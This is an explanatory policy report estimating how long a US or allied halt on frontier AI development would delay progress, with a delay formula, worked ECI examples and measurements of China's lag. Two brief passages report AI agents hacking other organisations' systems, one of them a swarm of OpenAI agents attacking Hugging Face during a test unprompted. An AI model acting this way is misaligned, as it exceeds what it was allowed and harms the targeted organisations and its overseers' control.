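# How long a US-only or allied halt would delay AI progress worldwide

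## What would be halted, and by which countries

A halt on AI development is a legally enforced ban on developing models more capable than those that exist, while existing models stay in use. No government has imposed one. If the United States did so alone, developers elsewhere, above all in China, would keep working, and one of them would probably at some point pass the level at which American developers had stopped. The halt would still cause some delay, which is the extra time before anyone reaches a stated capability level, compared with no halt. The delay could range from a few months to many years, depending on what the law bans and how many countries pass it.

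### What a frontier model is and what goes into it

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer in the world has reached at a given time. Frontier models are those at or near that level. In the summer of 2026 they included Mythos 5, from the San Francisco company Anthropic, and GPT-5.6, from OpenAI.

Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Later the developer sets the network tasks, many of them in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Training takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised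 chips. But the finished weights are a file, and anyone who steals that file has the model.

A developer needs chips, researchers, methods and data. Chhabra (2025), who heads national security policy at Anthropic, told the US Senate that leadership in AI takes energy, talent and above all compute (the processing power that chips supply), and that China lags meaningfully only on compute. Anthropic also ranks compute first in its paper on AI leadership in 2028. The company campaigns for tighter limits on chip exports to China, so it has a stake in that ranking. Better methods can partly make up for missing chips. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, relays analysts' reports that Chinese developers have cut the computation their models need by making parts of the attention mechanism (which relates each word to the others) more efficient.

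A trailing developer can also use the leader's finished model through distillation, which means sending a more capable model many questions and tasks and training its own model to produce similar answers. The follower doesn't need access to the weights, and it skips much of the costly search for good training material. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of fake accounts, according to The Decoder. During a halt, existing American models would stay on the market, so followers could keep distilling them. But they would have nothing newer to distil, and a model's answers are probably much more useful for catching up with that model than for overtaking it.

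### A halt and the measures that resemble it

People conflate several kinds of slowdown in public debate, but an estimate of the delay from one does not apply to the others.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of the present course, uses the most demanding definition of "halt". Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), defines a Halt as a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. The institute wants governments to build an "Off Switch" beforehand, the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping on demand. Under a global Halt, nobody could catch up except by cheating. A halt by one country or a group of allies would not bind other countries, and as the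 term is used for the estimates, it would not affect models already deployed.

Pacing means using rules to slow the advance of the frontier without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The rules he has since proposed include a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on his plans (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Under rules like these, American models keep improving, but more slowly, and followers keep getting newer models to learn from. A forecast of how China would fare against a paced American industry is therefore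 a poor guide to how it would fare against a halted one.

Companies have also paused training without any law requiring it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), both companies stopped training new models, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. The companies themselves decided when to resume.

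A freeze on new data centres would restrict only one input to AI progress, compute. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March 2026. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress enacts safeguards against the dangers of AI. Developers could still use better methods and data to train more capable models in their existing data centres, so the frontier would keep advancing and would slow only as the shortage of compute took effect. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that voters passed about 33 restrictive measures out of roughly 45 data-centre questions on local ballots in November 2026. Landes attributes the result mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the votes should not be counted as support for a halt.

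Another option is to delay public release, which Washington has already tried. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports, and OpenAI had to split the rollout of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar. Neither company had to stop work on its next model. *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, argues more generally that releasing new capabilities more slowly need not radically slow progress inside the company. Unlike a halt, a release delay may even widen the gap between countries, because the leader keeps advancing in private while followers have less to distil.

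### The three groups of countries

A halt by the United States alone would cover American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and younger firms such as Thinking Machines. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips, though factories in Taiwan make most of them. Kumari puts the American share of the world's compute at 74 per cent, citing Fortune's account of a White House report.

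**The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.** Britain would add to a US halt the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, as well as some smaller developers and the chip designer Arm. The EU would add Mistral AI in Paris, its best-known developer of general-purpose models. Neither Britain nor the EU manufactures many advanced AI chips, but the EU has ASML, in the Netherlands, the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto chips. ASML's optics supplier, Zeiss, is in Germany.

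A halt by this middle group would include the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines. This would not by itself cut off any supplies to China, because a halt binds developers of models. The members could also agree to stop selling or servicing the machines, but that would be a separate decision.

The **chip-supply coalition** is the same group plus Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processors, and Japanese companies supply production equipment and specialised chemicals. AI developers in these countries, such as Naver in South Korea and Sakana AI in Tokyo, are small by American standards, so the three countries matter to a halt mainly because chip-making depends on them.

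China is outside all three groups, as are its AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba and its AI chip designer Huawei. Canada, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states are also outside. These countries have far fewer frontier researchers than the United States, but firms could try to move there to escape a halt.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (the use of AI to do AI research). The number of signatures later passed 1,300. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed, and that both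 companies issued statements in support.

The request was modest. The signatories wanted the ability to brake and did not call for a stop or a pause, a distinction drawn in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not agree on much beyond that, either. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. What they did put their names to is a sentence about competition: every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That goes some way to explaining why leaders in the industry attach a condition when they speak well of a pause. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support one if he knew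 that other companies and countries would pause too, and Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. (Both remarks appear in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.)

Amodei's September essay went further than the letter. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being told to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that democratic countries try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But according to Kumari, he holds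 that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, since Chinese projects would otherwise move ahead, and he wants stricter chip controls and better protection against theft partly to widen that lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI that improves AI. He rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

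The proposal closest to a real halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September and introduced on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

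How closely the bill matches a halt as defined above depends on how it defines superintelligence and which systems it pauses. The release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar. It includes systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under this broader definition, the ban could arguably cover models already on sale, and since it extends to deployment, that would amount to a recall. Landes reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If that secondhand figure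 is right, the pause would start well below the frontier, because GPT-4 had probably passed that level by 2023.

The bill would impose a halt only in the United States. It would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere, but none of this would bind other countries on the day the pause began.

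The bill is unlikely to become law under the present government. It was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders intends to reintroduce it in the next one, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which should at least make hearings easier to get. President Trump could still veto the bill.

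### The reply from Washington

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on the administration's behalf, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress. A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times, which cites Reuters. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". That line is weaker evidence of his position than it looks, because in the same speech he announced that government documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super", and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes that he did not know the technical meaning of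 the term.

Chinese commentators were no more supportive of slowing down. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, predicted in a Global Times interview that no company would really slow down and said each wanted the others to. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded to the American debate by complaining about fear-mongering and confrontation.

Bessent's argument assumes that China would carry on and that it would soon reach the point where the Americans had stopped. The Center for American Progress disputes the first assumption, or at least treats it as open, since Chinese cooperation could change the calculation. The second needs numbers to support it, and neither Bessent nor Johnson gave any in these remarks. It also fits badly with White House officials' accusation that Chinese companies distill American models, because the more those companies do so, the more an American halt would slow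 them as well. mtslive makes a similar argument about pacing but admits that it is speculative.

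## How to calculate the delay

The delay from a halt depends on how fast Chinese developers would move afterwards and how far American developers would otherwise have got. Anyone quantifying Bessent's argument will probably start with the lag, the number of months by which China trails the United States, but the lag only describes past progress. If China trails by seven months, a halt could delay progress by seven months or by several years.

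### Lag, catch-up time and delay

The lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has today, so anyone can calculate it from past scores. For each day, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, takes the best Chinese model's score and finds when the leading American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. By this method, the lag has averaged seven months since 2023.

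Catch-up time is how long the follower will need from today to reach the leader's present level. It is a forecast, and it can differ a lot from the lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), written just after Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model, calls the lag the backward-looking gap and catch-up time the forward-looking gap. On its preliminary score, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. But the Chinese trend line doesn't reach the estimated score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April, until March 2027. The paper counts from Mythos Preview's launch and gives a gap of 11 months. Counted from mid-July, when Kimi K3 came out, the catch-up time was a little under eight months.

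The lag and the catch-up time differ because the lag depends on how fast the leader covered the distance, and the catch-up time depends on how fast the follower will cover it. A halt would probably widen the difference, since Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These estimates imply that Chinese developers would move at between a third and two thirds of the pace at which the Americans covered the same ground.

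The delay is the time between when AI would reach a given level without the halt and when it would reach that level with it. For example, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, it would have arrived in 2030, so the delay to superintelligence is ten years.

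### The fastest developer still running

The rule for a halt by any group of countries is:

*Delay to level L = the earliest date on which any developer outside the halt reaches L, minus the date on which the world would have reached L without the halt.*

Both dates are hypothetical. The first has to account for all the halt's effects on developers outside it, including the loss of newer models to distil and any gain from researchers who move abroad. Extending today's Chinese trend line is not enough, because that trend includes American help.

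The second date is when the first developer to reach that level would have done so without a halt, and that developer may not be American. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* shows trend lines crossing in late 2027 on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index of everyday usefulness, with China ahead from then on. It finds no such crossing on a broader index. If China also took the lead in general capability, an American halt would delay later levels only by slowing China down, since China would have reached them first without the halt.

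Because only the earliest date counts, adding a country to the halt lengthens the delay only if it stops or slows the fastest developer still running. For example, if the United States had already halted, adding France would not have changed the earliest date, because the French developer Mistral AI was behind a Chinese developer. In scores that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026, Mistral's best model scored 142.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157.3. The gap of about 15 points is roughly a year of recent frontier progress.

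Britain is a harder case because Epoch lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Its Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 in August, almost the same as Kimi K3. An American law would presumably bind Google and all its laboratories. But if the law let the London staff continue working with their existing chips and methods, the fastest developer outside the halt might be in London, and including Britain would matter a great deal.

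A country with no strong developer of its own can still lengthen the delay if the fastest remaining developer depends on something it supplies.

### A worked example

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient scale for an illustration. Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method also used in exam design. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent) and slope (how sharply scores rise with capability), then finds for each model the capability score that best predicts all its results. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

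According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. Epoch AI later fitted a trend starting in September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. That trend rises by 14 points a year and passes 167 in mid-October 2026.

Suppose the United States halts with its frontier at 167 and would otherwise have gained 15 points a year. China is seven months behind, which is 8.75 points at that rate, so it starts from 158.25. These are round figures for illustration, not a forecast.

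If China also gains 15 points a year with no newer American models to follow, it reaches 167 after seven months and 182 after one year and seven months. Without the halt, the Americans would have reached 182 after one year, so the delay to 182 is also seven months. The delay stays the same for every higher level, and it equals the lag only in this case.

If China moves at half that pace, 7.5 points a year, it needs 14 months to reach level 167 and three years and two months to reach 182, a delay of about 2.2 years for level 182. It needs five years and two months to reach level 197, which the Americans would have reached after two years, so the delay grows to about 3.2 years.

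| China's pace after the halt (ECI points a year) | Delay just above 167 | Delay to 182 | Delay to 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 11.25 | 9 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 15 up to 167, then 7.5 | 7 months | 19 months | 31 months |
| 7.5 | 14 months | 26 months | 38 months |

The general formula for a constant Chinese pace has two parts. If *g* is the gap in points at the start, *F* the frontier at the halt, *r* the American pace without the halt and *u* China's unaided pace, then for any level *L* above *F*:

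*delay = g/u + (L − F) × (1/u − 1/r)*

The first part of the delay is the time China takes to catch up to 167. The second is the extra time China takes, compared with the Americans, to progress beyond 167. This extra time is zero if China matches the American pace. At half that pace, it is one year for every year of American progress that the halt prevents. The halt does not delay progress to 167, because the Americans have already reached it and their models stay in use.

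The third row of the table may have the most realistic pattern, if not the most realistic numbers, because distillation would help Chinese developers reach 167 but would help them much less beyond it. A forecaster who measured only how quickly they closed the gap would see no slowdown for the first seven months and would underestimate the delay in reaching 197 by two years.

### What the straight lines leave out

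The frontier advances in jumps, when somebody releases a model. In the Epoch AI data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on 18 November. Epoch's fitted line passes 151 at the end of August, 11 weeks before anyone released a model that good. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and five points is four months of progress at 15 points a year. Errors of this size matter little for a delay of three years, but they could account for much of a delay of seven months.

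Release dates also don't show how good companies' unreleased models are. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch, though it may not have been the final version. If the law let companies keep finished but unreleased models, the US would stop somewhat above the best published score, and China would have further to go. China also couldn't distil those models to close the last part of the gap, unless somebody stole the weights.

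The example keeps the American pace at 15 points a year, although AI is already helping to build its successors. How much this will speed up progress is disputed. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities. A halt would prevent more progress if the American pace increased, but the effect on the delay depends on whether China accelerates too.

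Suppose that models at level 182 can double the pace of research for whoever has them. Without the halt, the US would go from 182 to 197 in six months instead of a year. If China's pace, normally half the American one, also doubles at 182, China needs one year instead of two, and the delay to 197 falls from 38 months to 32. If China lacks the chips to benefit and stays at 7.5 points a year, the delay rises to 44 months. In the extreme case, where progress beyond 182 becomes almost instantaneous for anyone who gets there, the delay to every higher level is 26 months, the same as the delay to 182. So the argument that a halt would delay progress far longer because AI is about to accelerate holds only if China couldn't accelerate in the same way.

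The United States might also resume development. AI Futures Project considers this option an advantage of slowing down at home, because Washington could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But resuming also shortens the delay in reaching higher levels. In the half-pace case, if the United States resumes after 14 months, just as China draws level, and again gains 15 points a year, it reaches 182 only 14 months late. The delay then stays at 14 months instead of growing to 26 or 38. The larger figures in the table apply only if the United States keeps its halt in force for years after China has overtaken it, which would be hard for any government to do.

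American developers might not resume at their old pace, either. AI Futures Project expects that during a pause, companies could generate training data for later use and human engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. It also warns that computing power not used for AI development during a long international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended, though it thinks this matters less for a domestic slowdown. If American developers resumed at 30 points a year, they would reach 182 six months after restarting, eight months later than they would have without the pause.

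Equal gains in ECI may not be equal increases in difficulty or danger. ECI has risen roughly linearly for two years, but whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI compared this measure with ECI, it used the logarithm of the time horizon because that made progress roughly linear. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from one hour to two is the same size as an increase from 100 hours to 200.

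Changing the scale doesn't change when developers reach a given level, so it can't change a delay calculated from known dates. But it can mislead someone estimating those dates. Assuming that China would move at half pace all the way from 158 to 197 means assuming that the last ten points would be no harder for it than the first ten. If later points need much larger training runs, a country short of chips would slow down as it progressed, and the delay to 197 would be longer than 38 months.

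### Choosing the level

An estimate of a delay means little without the level it refers to. At half pace, for example, the same halt delays the next small improvement by 14 months and level 197 by more than three years.

The same pattern appears in a model of a slowdown that has nothing to do with China. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's time horizons if OpenAI's compute grew more slowly. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments. Compute therefore enters twice. Since time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional:

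*growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of total research and training compute*

where *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

The paper tested one prediction of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within each family differ in compute but share training methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in a fairly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. The paper doesn't treat this result as decisive because it covers only two families and the line may flatten at the top.

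The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, it arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer for the harder target because less of the progress it requires happens before the slowdown. The size of these delays depends on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without needing more chips.

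Forecasts of when a milestone would arrive without a halt therefore affect the delay only if China slows down. Consider the Automated Coder, the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. In August 2026, median forecasts within AI Futures Project ranged from 2027 to 2030. If the milestone would have come one year after the halt began, China at half pace would reach it 26 months late. If it would have come after three years, the delay would be 50 months. At an equal pace, the delay would be seven months in both cases. Judging by the title of AI Futures Project's November update, which places the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all, the earlier forecasts have gained support since August.

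The level should also match the danger that the halt is meant to postpone, because a general index can hide large differences between skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on many of the coding benchmarks that Z.ai reported, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 in the British AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. A government worried about cyberattacks should calculate the delay to a stated level of hacking ability, which would probably be longer than the delay to the same general score.

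For people worried about losing control of AI, the level that matters is higher still. AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in AI development, when there are more capable systems to study and to help with safety research. A US halt in 2026 would provide much of its extra time before then. In the half-pace example, no system would exceed level 167 for the first 14 months, and any further delay would build up while Chinese developers led.

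## How far Chinese developers are behind today

The worked example started China seven months behind because that is Epoch AI's average since 2023. Epoch's figure on individual days has ranged from four to 14 months, and other analysts' 2026 estimates range from about five weeks to nine months. The analysts tested different skills on different dates, and some of the most quoted figures don't measure time.

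### Tests of general ability

Epoch's maximum lag of 14 months dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Under Epoch's method, the lag falls only when a Chinese developer releases a better model. Until then, it grows by a day every day, whether or not American developers release anything. In mid-December 2025, for example, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

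The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), also found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks in five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gave each field equal weight. Its statistical model is Epoch's without the slopes, so the chance that a model of capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ is

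*p = σ(θ − δ)*

where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when capability and difficulty match. V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, from August 2025. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

By June the lag on CAISI's tests had shrunk to about six months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. But some of this improvement may come from a change of tests. The later assessment doesn't test abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had scored 46 per cent against GPT-5.5's 79. On seven of the eight benchmarks used for both Chinese models, their scores were within about two points of each other.

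### Tests of hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the lag in hacking ability only. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute had previously found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

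The low end comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The high end comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't among the best models at hacking even then, so V4 Pro's lag was longer than seven months. The headline range leaves that result out. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

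AISI also says that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 hadn't matched it by July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine to exploit. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The assessment doesn't convert these results into a lag in months.

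Z.ai may have closed some of the distance since. In August it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed the delay (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). However, a developer's description of its own model is much weaker evidence than a government test.

### Kimi K3 and the swings of 2026

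In June, former White House AI czar David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* called the lead "gone". The main evidence came from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites, and it ranked above the seven-week-old Opus 4.8 for general text.

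*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calculated the lag of this one model in several ways:

| Method | Kimi K3's lag in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps by itself) and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. ECI covers a wider range of tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The ECI rows use a preliminary score of 155.5, which Epoch AI later raised to 157.3, but the revision hardly changes the estimated lag. Epoch's fitted trend for the frontier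 passes 157.3 in early February, a little over five months before Kimi K3 came out. The lead in July was therefore shorter than usual, but it had not vanished.

The gap then probably grew again. If Kimi K3 had still been the best Chinese model in mid-October, it would have been eight months behind the same trend line, but both Chinese and American developers released newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, cites an Epoch AI report that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. This secondhand figure is Epoch's newest comparison of an American and a Chinese model. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

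The claim that China may be up to nine months behind comes from the same Tom's Hardware article, and is a projection rather than a measurement. The article starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. It then projects that the gap would reach nine months if American companies' measures against distillation slow Chinese developers further.

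Some evidence supports the direction of that projection. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not arrive until about the middle of 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November, and claims that a new design lets it perform like models several times its size. If that claim doesn't hold up, the lag will grow by a month for every month the flagships are late.

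### Why a percentage is not a length of time

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, puts the best Chinese model only 2.7 per cent behind the best American one. This percentage is misleading because it is calculated from human preference ratings, which, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap even though the models hadn't changed. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, because it gives the chance that people will prefer one model's answer to the other's.

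If the leading models are rated at about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. On the Elo scale used in chess, that means people would choose the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. To turn 40 points into months, one would have to know how long the American leaders took to gain their last 40 points, which could have been six weeks or a year. Voters also mostly can't tell which of two models is better at tasks they couldn't check themselves, such as a long proof or a computer break-in, so two models can have similar ratings but differ widely on the hardest work.

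Other percentages have the same problem. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at a record low of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published on 9 October by the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a new record low of about 3 per cent. Seven weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis index was 28 per cent below Fable 5.2's. These percentages come from different scales, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its own, so the increase doesn't mean that Chinese developers fell that far behind in seven weeks.

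### What could make the measured lag wrong

Developers can train a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and a follower that does this more than the leader will look closer to the leader than it is. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI put the gap at eight months. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and two of them are not public. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 16 points behind on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI measured it at 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8. I would trust the private tests more, although two tests can't represent all of software engineering, let alone general ability.

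Because a model's skills are uneven, its general score can overstate or understate its lag in a particular skill. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking, the skill that worries governments most. Kimi K3's general score probably understates its lag in hacking.

The measured lag also leaves out unreleased models. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds two months to the American lead for this reason, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold models internally for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The adjustment should reflect the difference between the two waiting times, since Chinese developers may also have better unreleased models. The two-month figure is the analyst's personal estimate, and Mythos Preview's six-week wait makes it plausible but is not enough to establish it.

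The right correction also changes over time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that American companies were holding back more than usual in July because they didn't know what the government would let them release. If so, the timing of American releases caused part of the narrowing in July and part of the widening in the autumn, and the true lag changed less than the published one.

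The scores also leave out efficiency. The same analysis argues that Kimi K3 needs more computation than American models to reach a given answer, and that a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies. Chinese models are still cheap for customers. For hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost about $6 a task and Opus 4.6 about $15. Prices reflect profit margins and subsidies, so they don't show how much computation each model uses.

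### A range for late 2026

A lag of five to nine months is defensible for late 2026, and about seven months is the best single figure.

The low end is based on Kimi K3's lag of about five months on ECI in July. It assumes that newer Chinese models have kept pace and does not correct for unreleased American ones. Two comparisons of open-weight with closed models give slightly shorter lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same number from Mozilla. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these comparisons closely approximate one between countries.

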